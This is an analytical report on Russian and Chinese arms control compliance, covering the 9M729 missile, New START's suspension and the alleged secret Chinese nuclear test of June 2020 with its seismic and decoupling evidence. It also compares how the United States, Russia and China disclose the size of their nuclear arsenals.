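In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said they too had evidence that Russia was using chloropicrin, and that its use of chemical weapons was growing, according to a Moscow Times article reprinted by IDSA (2025). The Kremlin called the accusations baseless. Ukraine alleges 9,905 chemical attacks since 2022, but outside investigators have not confirmed that total. The general charge is credible because three intelligence services agree on it.

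### Open breaches and lawful exits

Russia's record on long-range nuclear weapons was much better for most of the period after the Cold War. Ford, who describes Russian cheating at length, calls this area a "success story". The State Department found that Russia had complied with START I, the 2002 Moscow Treaty and, through 2020, New START.

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and required regular exchanges of data. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume after the pandemic, and in November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's commission in Egypt. The United States declared in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty. Geopolitical Futures' *Daily Memo* notes that Russian officials blamed American military support for Ukraine. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February.

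New START had a withdrawal clause but no clause allowing suspension. Russia accused the United States of improperly removing more than 100 launchers and bombers from the treaty's count. Washington said it had converted them so that they could no longer serve a nuclear role, as the treaty permitted. This was a real technical dispute, but it was a matter for the treaty's commission, which Russia was refusing to attend.

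The suspension was public, but it made cheating easier to hide. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* explains that the United States lost the regular data it needed to check Russia's promise to keep the treaty's limits. The State Department could not confirm that Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2024 and thought it might have gone slightly over for part of the year. The United States continued to notify Russia before ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, according to the State Department.

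Russia suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 without a clear basis in its terms. Its grievance was that it had ratified an updated version, while the United States and other NATO members refused to do so until Russia met its commitments to remove troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia remained a party for 16 years without meeting its obligations, then gave notice and lawfully withdrew in November 2023.

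Russia also gave the required notice before leaving the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021, a year after the United States. The earlier dispute over flights near Georgia's breakaway regions was about a rule that aircraft must stay at least 10 kilometers from the border of a country outside the treaty. Russia applied the rule to Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which it recognizes as independent countries.

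Russia's conduct under an agreement to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium is less clearly a breach. Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, and the United States said that the suspension had no legal effect but was not in itself a violation. Russia objected that the United States wanted to dilute and bury its plutonium instead of burning it in reactors, the agreed method. Russia formally abandoned the agreement in October 2025. This withdrawal and the revoked test ban ratification show that Russia sometimes gives up commitments openly, as the United States does.

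### How long the hidden breaches lasted

The table counts from the date the treaty bound Moscow or, if later, from when the prohibited activity began.

| Hidden breach | Start | First detection or accusation | What exposed it | Moscow's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germ weapons program | 1975 | 1980, after 5 years | An anthrax leak, then a defector in 1989 | Admitted in 1992 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1979–1981 | 1983, after 2 to 4 years | Satellite photographs | Admitted in 1989 |
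| 9M729 missile | Flight tests from 2008 | 2013, after 5 years | American intelligence, by undisclosed means | Admits the missile, denies the violation |
| Undeclared nerve agents | 1997 | 2003, after about 6 years | Intelligence on incomplete declarations, then the 2018 poisoning | Denied |

The date for the 9M729 missile is when American diplomats confronted Russia, though intelligence agencies may have noticed the tests earlier. The other dates also mark suspicion rather than proof. The Soviet germ weapons program ran for 17 years under the Biological Weapons Convention before President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Many governments were persuaded that Russia had kept novichok only after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England.

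These delays probably make detection look quicker than it is, because they cover only the breaches that were discovered. A huge radar was easier to find than a laboratory inside an ordinary building. The two admissions also came from leaders who wanted better relations with Washington, and Putin has made no comparable admission.

None of the four hidden breaches took place where inspectors regularly checked for such violations. The biological convention had no inspections, the ABM Treaty relied on satellites for verification, and inspections under the INF Treaty had ended before the missile tests. Chemical weapons inspectors visited only the sites that Russia declared. Moscow's better compliance with START I and New START, which had regular inspections, suggests that inspections helped. But those treaties also limited American forces, which gave Russia another reason to comply. Russia could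 also refuse to admit inspectors when it no longer wanted them.

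## The charges against China

China has never admitted a breach comparable to the Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar or germ weapons program, and most of the formal charges against it are weaker than those against Russia. For years the US State Department has expressed doubts about China's biological work, its research on chemical agents and its missile-related exports. In February 2026 it added a much more specific charge, that China secretly exploded a nuclear device on June 22, 2020.

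### Biological work, chemical agents and missile exports

In 2005 the State Department said that China still had parts of an offensive biological weapons program, in violation of the convention it had joined in 1984. Recent editions of the Compliance Report say instead that the department does not know whether China eliminated the program. The department is also concerned about current research that could be used for either medicine or weapons, such as work on potent toxins at military medical institutes. China says it never had such a program.

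The department has also said it cannot certify China's compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, because Chinese scientists have studied toxins and drug-like chemicals that could incapacitate or kill. The convention permits research for medical and protective purposes, so the charge depends on the purpose of the research, which outsiders cannot easily determine.

The charge about missile exports concerns a political commitment China made in November 2000 not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The State Department says Chinese companies have nevertheless kept supplying controlled parts and materials to missile programs in countries such as Iran and Pakistan. The United States has sanctioned many of these companies by name, but the sales broke the government's pledge only if officials approved them or chose not to stop them.

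### The accusation of February 2026

On February 6, 2026, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. He gave a date for only one test, June 22, 2020, and did not give its size. He added that the Chinese military had muffled its tests because it knew they violated "test ban commitments". Seismic data cannot show a motive, so either the United States has other intelligence or DiNanno inferred the motive from the concealment.

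American officials had been less definite before. In August 2019, according to Liang, the State Department said that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". That wording could cover experiments the test ban permits. A former senior official told CNN, in a report carried by KION, that the government had declassified the information about the 2020 test.

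Eleven days after DiNanno's speech, Yeaw presented some of the evidence at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. As Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion. He declined to estimate the yield or to say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings.

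On February 23 Yeaw named the station, Makanchi, and said the signal indicated a "single fire explosion", according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*. Mining companies usually set off rows of charges a fraction of a second apart, so a single explosion would be evidence against a mining blast, though it could still be one large charge of conventional explosives. Makanchi belongs to the test ban organization's network, so seismologists outside the American government could examine the same signal.

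### How seismologists judge a small event

An underground explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction. This produces strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground along their path, and relatively weak shear waves, which move it from side to side. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other along a fault, producing much stronger shear waves.

Seismologists therefore compare the two kinds of wave. If the event is large enough, they also compare the compressional waves with the slower waves that travel along the earth's surface. They estimate the event's depth too, because one ten kilometers down is almost certainly natural.

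This works well for big explosions. The global network can fairly easily identify a 150-kiloton test, which is roughly equivalent to a magnitude 5.5 earthquake (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, the ground moves roughly 500 times less at 2.75. The surface waves from such a small event tend to disappear into background noise, and only the nearest or most sensitive stations record anything.

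Relying on a single station is a serious limitation because a fault sends out stronger shear waves in some directions than in others. A station in a direction where they are weak can record an earthquake that looks like an explosion, and only readings from other directions would correct the mistake. In 1997 the CIA initially mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the Polish institute PISM.

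Comparing a seismic event with older records can help identify it. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur looked more like those from earlier earthquakes in the region than those from past nuclear tests. Liang cites two experts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, who wrote that such comparisons might reveal new explosions as small as a few tons at known test sites. But the new explosion would have to be close to an old one, within several kilometers if the seismic station is at regional distance.

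### Muffling an explosion

A government that wants to hide a test can also shrink the seismic signal by setting off the device in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. Normally, rock surrounds the device tightly and carries the force of the blast outward. In a cavity, much of the energy heats and compresses the air instead, so the walls receive a weaker push.

The United States tested whether a cavity could hide a nuclear explosion by setting one off in a Mississippi salt dome, and the Soviet Union carried out its own experiments. Kitov (2026) estimates in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that a cavity about 20 meters in radius could hide an explosion of about one kiloton.

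How much a cavity muffles the blast depends on its shape and the surrounding material. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, estimated the June 2020 signal at 3 to 15 tons. The table multiplies that estimate by the reduction factors Kitov gives for tunnels and a 2012 National Academy of Sciences report, cited by Liang, gives for rock and salt.

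| Where the explosion took place | Reduction in the signal | Actual yield, in tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| Packed tightly in rock | None | 3–15 |
| A long, tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 15–150 |
| A large cavity in rock | 20 to 40 times | 60–600 |
| A large cavity in salt | Up to 70 times | Up to 1,050 |

A test with a yield of hundreds of tons could therefore have produced the signal. But the larger figures are based on the assumption that the event was a decoupled explosion, so they are not evidence that it was one.

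Analysts also disagree about the geology. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, write that the site is built into a salt lake and is therefore suited to decoupling. Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite or other types of rock. The figures for rock seem the safer guide, because salt on a dry lake bed is not the same as a thick deposit deep underground. The 2012 report also warned that cheating would be technically difficult because it is uncertain how much a cavity would muffle a blast.

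The geology also affects whether radioactive debris, the most direct proof of a nuclear test, can be detected. Seismic waves may show that something exploded, but not that the explosion was nuclear. Kitov points out that debris may seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock, whereas a thick salt deposit could seal it in. When Osugi wrote in March 2026, nobody had announced finding such debris from the alleged test.

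### What independent analysts found

The test ban organization issued two statements that sound different but are compatible. In the first, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), Floyd said on February 6 that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" on June 22, 2020. On February 17, Floyd (2026) said that it had detected two very small events that day, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. Both were far below the 500 tons at which the network can identify an explosion, and its data alone were not enough to determine their cause.

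Osugi finds it unclear why the second statement came so much later. One possible reason is that DiNanno had given only a date, while Yeaw gave a time the organization could check. The first statement did not deny that the network recorded small shocks that day.

The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) points out that the coordinates in the second statement are more than 100 kilometers from the old test site. They are also roughly 60 kilometers from each other. The coordinates are therefore hard to reconcile with Yeaw's account of a single explosion at Lop Nur. But NORSAR found the signal at only one station and said it could not locate the source precisely, so the coordinates do not rule out the test site.

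NORSAR's analysis is probably the most useful, because NORSAR independently examined the signal on which Yeaw relied. Its seismologists found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. However, Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and that a natural event was still possible. NORSAR says it can neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test, which is a much weaker conclusion than Yeaw's.

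Kitov searched the network's data from June 21 to 23 for weak signals that resembled past events in a wide area around Lop Nur. His software found 30 events, 12 of them on June 22. He thought most came from mines and other industry because of their timing and location. He did not know the time of the alleged test, and no analyst had reviewed the detections, so his search cannot settle whether the test took place. It does suggest that small shocks are common in the region and that one on June 22 is not suspicious in itself.

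Rodgers and Bermudez of CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared commercial satellite photographs of the northern tunnel area from March 26, 2020, and June 25, three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change. But Lop Nur is large, China could have used another part of it, and a deep underground explosion may not leave a visible mark.

They also searched earthquake databases and found no event at the site. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometers away, an hour and twenty minutes after the time Yeaw gave. Kitov found what appears to be the same earthquake and judged it too strong to mistake for a hidden test. Rodgers and Bermudez cite only Floyd's first statement, so they do not consider the two small events.

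PISM notes that the event, if it was an explosion, may have been conventional. It also suggests that American analysts could have misread a subcritical experiment, which the test ban permits. In these experiments, explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They normally use far less than several tons of explosives, so this explanation seems less likely for this signal.

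China would have reasons to test, since it has far less test data than the United States and is developing new weapons. According to the 2012 report, explosions below 100 tons can help with safety checks and simple low-yield designs, while larger ones can help improve warheads. Rodgers and Bermudez add that a safety experiment may have produced a nuclear yield by accident, as some American ones did.

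Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear program at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that he takes the accusation seriously because it fits years of expansion at Lop Nur, including at least one new tunnel. But China could use new tunnels for permitted experiments, as the United States does in Nevada.

### China's denial and later developments

China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, did not directly address the charge in his first reply (Reuters, carried by ThePrint). Five days later, Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, said that Floyd's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). Floyd's statement does not show this, because the network might not detect a small explosion. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that China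 denied the charge without commenting on the two small events.

Rombach and Wirth's *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, published by the German institute SWP, treats the accusation as unconfirmed and considers what it would mean if it proved true.

The American experiment in Nevada on September 30 was aimed specifically at detecting decoupled explosions and used radioactive tracers alongside chemical explosives, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the kind of secret testing that Washington alleges. The experiment suggests that such explosions are still difficult to recognize, but it does not show how strong the American evidence about 2020 is.

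Rodgers and Bermudez offer a possible explanation for Washington's greater confidence. The United States ran similar experiments between 2021 and 2023, and the results may have helped analysts reinterpret older data. If so, publishing that analysis would let other seismologists check the accusation.

### Which promise a test would break

A nuclear test in 2020 would have broken China's 1996 testing moratorium, which is a political commitment. DiNanno said Russian and Chinese testing violated "their respective moratoria". Liang describes DiNanno's accusation as the first direct American charge that China violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty. This is a stronger charge than breaking a moratorium, because a signatory's duty before the treaty enters into force is legally binding.

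The test ban treaty itself did not bind China in 2020 because it was not in force. It is debatable whether a small secret explosion would breach the interim duty. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, so even a small one is what it exists to prevent. A defender of China could reply that one test of a few tons would not make the treaty pointless, but that would be hard to argue if China tested repeatedly to develop new warheads.

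The size of the explosion also matters for the moratorium. The treaty does not define a nuclear test explosion, and Rodgers and Bermudez say that governments have no agreed definition. Liang says that the negotiating countries all understood the treaty to set the zero-yield standard, but it is harder to hold a government to an understanding that is not written into the text. This disagreement does not matter for a test with a yield of hundreds of tons, because no reasonable reading of a testing halt would allow it.

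If the accusation is true, China secretly broke a political commitment and probably its interim duty as a signatory. This would be serious evidence of bad faith, particularly if the military hid the test because it knew such tests were forbidden. The test would still differ legally from the Soviet germ weapons program, which violated a treaty in force.

### The proof against China and against Russia

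The evidence for the alleged Chinese test is much weaker than in the main Russian cases. Moscow admitted two of those breaches, foreign laboratories supported the charge about novichok, and allied intelligence supported the charge about the 9M729 missile.

According to PISM, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the American charge against China by mid-February 2026. PISM is somewhat reassured that members of Congress with access to the secret evidence have not disputed it. Their silence is weak evidence for the charge, because they may not be able to discuss the secret evidence in public.

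The closest Russian comparison is the American charge that Russia has also conducted very small nuclear tests. There is even less public evidence for that charge. Washington has given a date, a time and a seismic station for the Chinese case, so outsiders can check at least part of it. Anyone who accepts the charge against Russia on the strength of the Compliance Report therefore has little reason to dismiss the one against China.

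The missile export charge has the strongest public evidence. Sanctions notices name companies, and in 2014 American prosecutors indicted a Chinese businessman, Li Fangwei, whom they accused of supplying Iran's missile program. This evidence supports the claim that China controlled its exporters poorly, but not necessarily that its leaders intended to break the pledge. The seismic event is the only public evidence for the testing charge. The public evidence on biological and chemical weapons shows research with possible military uses but does not establish a breach.

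The strongest objection to this standard is that a secretive state leaves little public evidence. China has no independent press or opposition legislature to investigate a weapons program, and a Chinese scientist who exposed one would face severe punishment. In 1980 independent experts thought the American evidence about Sverdlovsk was thin, but the accusation proved correct. A lack of public proof is therefore weaker evidence of innocence for China than it would be for a more open country.

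Secrecy is a good reason to demand verification, but it does not prove a particular accusation. If outsiders would see almost no evidence whether or not China had tested, the lack of evidence barely changes the odds that it did. They have to rely on their prior view of China and their trust in American intelligence, which was right about Soviet biological weapons and wrong about Iraq's weapons programs.

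China has sometimes added to the suspicion. PISM notes that the State Department's 2020 report complained that China had blocked data from its monitoring stations. The test ban organization said that year the data had been flowing without interruption since August 2019, so blocked data does not explain why so little evidence exists from June 2020.

Once in force, the test ban treaty would provide better ways to investigate. *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026) lists consultations, confidence-building measures and on-site inspections.

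Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the United States, Russia and China allow reciprocal visits to their test sites in the meantime. A visit to Lop Nur six years later might reveal little about what happened there in June 2020, but regular access would make future accusations easier to check.

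## What each state discloses about its nuclear arsenal

American officials criticize China for secrecy about its nuclear weapons, apart from any accusation of cheating. The United States has published the exact size of its warhead stockpile for every year through 2023. Neither China nor Russia has ever published a total, although Russia for years gave the United States detailed information about part of its arsenal.

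### The American figures

American law makes the size of the stockpile secret by default. The number is not declassified automatically, and the Energy and Defense departments must both agree to publish it, according to a Federation of American Scientists request for an update. In 1993 the Energy Department released the totals for 1945 to 1961. Later figures stayed secret until May 2010, when the Obama administration announced that the United States had 5,113 warheads as of September 2009 and published the totals back to 1962. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) expected the release to set a standard for judging other countries.

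The count includes active and inactive warheads but excludes retired ones awaiting dismantlement, according to the US Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The 2010 release did not commit the government to updates, so each new figure has required a separate decision. The Obama administration published most of these figures. The table lists the first release and the main decisions since 2018.

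| Date | President | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Obama | Released the 2009 figure, 5,113 |
| 2018 | Trump | Released the 2017 figure, 3,822 |
| April 2019 | Trump | Refused to release the 2018 figure |
| Late 2020 | Trump | Refused to release the 2020 figure |
| October 2021 | Biden | Released the 2020 figure, 3,750, and the missing years |
| 2023 and February 2024 | Biden | Refused three requests for newer figures |
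| July 2024 | Biden | Released the 2023 figure, 3,748, and the missing years |

The first Trump administration never explained why it stopped disclosing the size of the US nuclear stockpile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* found no security reason for the 2019 refusal and pointed out that the administration was itself complaining about Russian and Chinese secrecy. In 2020, officials said only that they could not declassify the number "at this time", according to the federation's *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size*.

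The US stockpile grew by 20 warheads between September 2018 and September 2019, according to the missing figures, which the Biden administration released in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* suggested that the increase might have come from a new low-yield warhead or from retired weapons brought back into the stockpile. The change was small, but nobody outside the government could have confirmed it at the time.

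Biden then stopped the releases too. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* says the reason was probably Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On June 6, 2023, his officials turned down a request for the latest number. The same day, the American ambassador spoke at an international session on nuclear transparency and had to use the figure from 2020.

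The second Trump administration does not appear to have released a newer total. In the United States' (2026) statement to a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May, Yeaw cited openness about the stockpile "as recently as September 2023", the date of the count Biden published in 2024. Yeaw also said that Washington had just proposed transparency measures to the other recognized nuclear powers. Two months later, the warhead agency NNSA blacked out an entire unclassified summary of a study on aging plutonium, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026).

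American disclosure therefore depends on who is in office, though not simply on party, since both Trump and Biden released some figures and withheld others. Even in years when it withheld figures, the government published budgets and plans for its nuclear forces, and Congress questioned officials about them. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) still rates the United States as the most transparent of the nine nuclear-armed countries.

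### China's silos and its white paper

In 2021 outside researchers examining commercial satellite photographs found three large fields of missile silos under construction in China. The fields have room for up to 320 launchers, according to Korda (2026), one of those researchers, in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. China has also built about 30 silos at older bases. It had around 140 other launchers for intercontinental missiles, according to Liang (2026) in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, so the new silos could more than triple its number of such launchers.

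China publicly displays some of its nuclear weapons. A military parade in September 2025 included a vehicle that seems designed to load missiles into silos, and in July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometers into the Pacific. Such displays can reveal what kinds of weapons China has, but not how many.

On November 27, 2025, Beijing published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. In it, the government says that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level national security requires and will never join a nuclear arms race. It calls these forces "lean and effective" and says it is modernizing them to protect China and global stability. It says it is improving their early warning, their command and control, and their ability to get past missile defenses, respond quickly and survive an attack.

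The white paper does not give a warhead total or a target for the size of the force, and it does not mention the silo fields. Its list of improvements comes close to confirming an American claim that China wants to be able to launch its missiles before incoming ones land, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). The Chinese government blames American policy for the dangers China faces but does not say how many weapons those dangers require. Without a number, a "minimum level" could mean 200 warheads or 1,000. A Chinese spokesperson repeated the phrase when Western governments complained again in April 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

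### How outsiders estimate a stockpile

Without an official count, analysts start with how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium a country has produced. Every nuclear warhead needs one or the other, so the amount produced limits how many the country could have built. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) used this method to dispute a Georgetown University study suggesting that China might have 3,000 warheads. An arsenal of that size would need 9 to 12 tons of weapons-grade plutonium and 45 to 75 tons of highly enriched uranium, or roughly 3 to 4 kilograms of plutonium and 15 to 25 kilograms of uranium per warhead. FAS saw no public evidence that China had produced close to these amounts.

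The ceiling is an estimate, and a country may not have turned all its material into weapons. Analysts therefore also count launchers, mostly from satellite photographs, and assume a number of warheads for each. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) is part of the Nuclear Notebook, a long-running series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It estimates that China has about 620 warheads, broken down as follows.

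| Weapons | Launchers | Assumption | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-31B missiles in silos | 320 | China has made about half the warheads they will eventually carry | 150 |
| Other intercontinental missiles | 155 | One to five warheads each, depending on the type | 259 |
| DF-26 intermediate-range missiles | 300 | About a third have a nuclear role | 100 |
| Submarine missiles | 72 | One warhead each | 72 |
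| Bombers | 20 | One warhead each | 20 |
| Weapons not yet in service | – | China has made some of their warheads in advance | 19 |

The estimated size of China's arsenal depends heavily on assumptions. The total would be about 790 warheads if China already had one for every DF-31B silo, and about 820 if all its DF-26 missiles had a nuclear role.

Photographs reveal a silo much more easily than its contents. The Pentagon says China has probably put missiles in more than 100 of the new silos. Korda and his colleagues have not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm this, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence. A missile in a silo may also have no warhead on it, because China is thought to store most of its warheads separately.

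In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China's stockpile had stayed in the low 600s of warheads through 2024 and was on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. SIPRI's figure matches the Nuclear Notebook's, but this adds little confidence because the two share a source. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), which contains SIPRI's estimate, summarizes the same researchers' work for the Notebook. The Pentagon's figure is a better check, but it is not fully independent, since the Notebook uses Pentagon reports for some of its launcher counts.

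All of these figures show large growth since 2020. Rubio's starting figure, in the low 200s, implies that the stockpile has roughly tripled. The Notebook's estimate rose from about 500 warheads in January 2024 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2024, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024*) to about 600 in March 2025 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025*). It has risen by only 20 since then, and the Pentagon also reports slower production.

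Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, thinks a slowdown makes no sense while China is adding launchers and expanding its warhead factories. He cites a 2019 analysis that estimated China had enough material for 3,878 warheads. That many warheads would require about 12 to 16 tons of plutonium at the rate FAS used. The factories are good evidence that China plans to build more warheads, but not of how many it has finished. Korda notes that China cannot currently make plutonium in large quantities, although the Pentagon expects two new reactors to change that.

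American disclosures give some idea of how reliable outside estimates of nuclear arsenals are. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was 13 warheads off the official American figure in 2010 and 40 off in 2024. But it estimated that there were 1,336 retired American warheads when there were about 2,000, according to its *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*. Analysts could not see that dismantlement had slowed. Since they missed by a third in the most open nuclear-armed country, their figures for China could be further off than their agreement on around 600 warheads suggests.

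### What Russia shared and with whom

Russia publishes no stockpile total. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has about 4,400 warheads available for use, while the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600.

New START gave Washington a much closer view of one part of Russia's arsenal, its deployed long-range forces. The two countries exchanged data on these forces twice a year. By the time Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The two governments kept most of the details private, but the State Department published totals for both countries. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one release listed 1,512 deployed warheads for Russia and 1,585 for the United States.

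These totals left out warheads in storage and all of Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. The treaty also counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, however many it could carry. Still, inspections made the totals more dependable than a number a government simply announces. After Russia stopped sharing data, the United States published its own New START totals once more, in May 2023, and then stopped as well.

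Russia disclosed a good deal about its arsenal, but mostly to the United States, under a treaty that required both countries to exchange the same kinds of information. China has never been under such a treaty, but it could still voluntarily publish the total size of its arsenal.

### The promises on reporting

No treaty obliges any of the three countries to publish the size of its arsenal, but they have made weaker promises. In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for "increased transparency" from the recognized nuclear powers about their nuclear capabilities, and agreed that all members should report regularly on disarmament. In 2010 the members repeated the commitment to report and encouraged the nuclear powers to adopt a standard form.

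The five nuclear powers agreed on a common reporting framework in 2014, but the quality of their reports has varied widely, according to Mukhatzhanova's *Transparency and Accountability* (2026). She describes China as traditionally the least open of the five about its capabilities. China has also opposed proposals to let other members question the nuclear powers in formal sessions about their reports. Russia sees no need to improve the present system. The United States has supported better reporting, though less actively than Britain and France.

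China and Russia want countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons to report too. The demand is reasonable in itself, since these countries may host American bombs or help plan their use. But American allies object that the treaty recognizes no such category of members, and their dispute with China was the main reason a 2025 meeting could not adopt new reporting rules.

### The case for Chinese secrecy

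To disarm China in a surprise attack, a country would have to destroy nearly all of China's nuclear weapons before China could fire them. An attacker that does not know how many weapons there are or where to find them cannot be sure that none will survive, so uncertainty can make a small force a better deterrent. Publishing even the total number would reduce that uncertainty, because an attacker would then know how many weapons it still had to find.

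According to Clarke (2025), Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang traces China's nuclear secrecy to the decades when it was much weaker than its nuclear rivals. China prioritized building up its forces and keeping them secret over reassuring other countries. Rust (2025), a China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that an end to this secrecy would not necessarily be a good sign, because it could mean China was moving away from a defensive posture. That is possible, but China could disclose the size of its arsenal without changing how it would use its weapons.

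The Cold War gives the Chinese argument some support. Washington and Moscow told each other very little during the first two decades of their nuclear rivalry. *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) points out that the two countries negotiated formal transparency measures only after their long-range arsenals had become nearly equal in the early 1970s. China, which has about a sixth as many warheads as the US stockpile, can say that it has not reached that stage.

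Beijing also says that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and offers its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the main example. But nobody can check intentions, and the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”* calls the promise unverifiable. It also suggests that a force able to launch on warning would go beyond the promise. Later leaders could drop the promise in a day, but would need years to build several hundred missiles.

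### Why the argument weakens as the force grows

Hiding a few missiles matters a great deal to a country with only 20, but less to China, which has about 620 warheads for missiles on trucks, in submarines and in hundreds of silos. An attacker who knew China's total would still have little hope of destroying them all. Satellites have already revealed where the silos are, but China could publish a total and still hide which silos hold missiles and where its mobile launchers are. Britain and France have smaller arsenals than China and have disclosed more about their size.

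Defenders of Beijing respond that American missile defenses might shoot down some of the Chinese missiles that survived a first strike. China cares about how many would get through, which could be far below 620. But the same reasoning could justify secrecy about an arsenal of almost any size, as long as the United States keeps improving its defenses.

According to Rust, Wu has suggested that China may now be confident enough in its arsenal to take up measures that reduce nuclear risks. Clarke raises the less hopeful possibility that Beijing will consider arms control with Washington only once it has at least as many weapons. On current figures, China would have to build about 3,000 more warheads to match the United States.

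Secrecy also has disadvantages for China. Foreign planners who cannot rule out a high number may prepare for it, and claims such as the 3,000-warhead estimate are harder to dismiss when Beijing publishes no figure. But an honest total would not have removed the alarm, because Washington objects to the growth of the arsenal as well as the secrecy.

### Why openness is easier for the United States

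The United States gives up little by publishing its warhead total, so its openness is weak evidence that it is more willing to take risks for the sake of trust. Roughly 970 of its about 3,700 warheads are on submarine missiles, which are very hard to find at sea, and knowing the total would not help an attacker destroy them. Washington also waited 65 years to publish a current figure, by which time the stockpile had fallen by more than four-fifths from its 1967 peak of 31,255.

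Arsenal size does not fully explain the difference in disclosure, since Russia has more warheads than the United States but publishes no total. American officials face questions from Congress and information requests from private groups, and they sometimes release what is requested. The Federation of American Scientists repeatedly asked for warhead numbers between 2022 and 2024 and was refused, but it received them after writing to President Biden. In China, even many senior officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy, according to Semafor's summary of an essay by Tong Zhao.

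American critics of disclosure say it has not persuaded other countries to follow. Russia and China, at least, have published no totals in the 16 years since the first American release. FAS replies that the numbers let American diplomats rebut rumors of a secret buildup and press others to be more open, and that the public has a right to them anyway. Those benefits do not depend on China's response, but they shrink each time the United States withholds a figure.

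### What secrecy suggests about verification

China violates no binding obligation by keeping the size of its nuclear arsenal secret, just as the United States violated none when it withheld its own figures. As with the testing charge, secrecy alone does not show that China is cheating. At most, China has done little to honor a vague political commitment to greater transparency.

China's secrecy is better evidence of how it would approach verification, which usually begins with declarations. START I required each party to declare the numbers and locations of its missiles and bombers, then admit inspectors and accept continuous monitoring at some sites. China will not publish any totals or answer formal questions about its own report, so it would probably resist all of these steps. Its negotiators might not even have the information they would need to declare.

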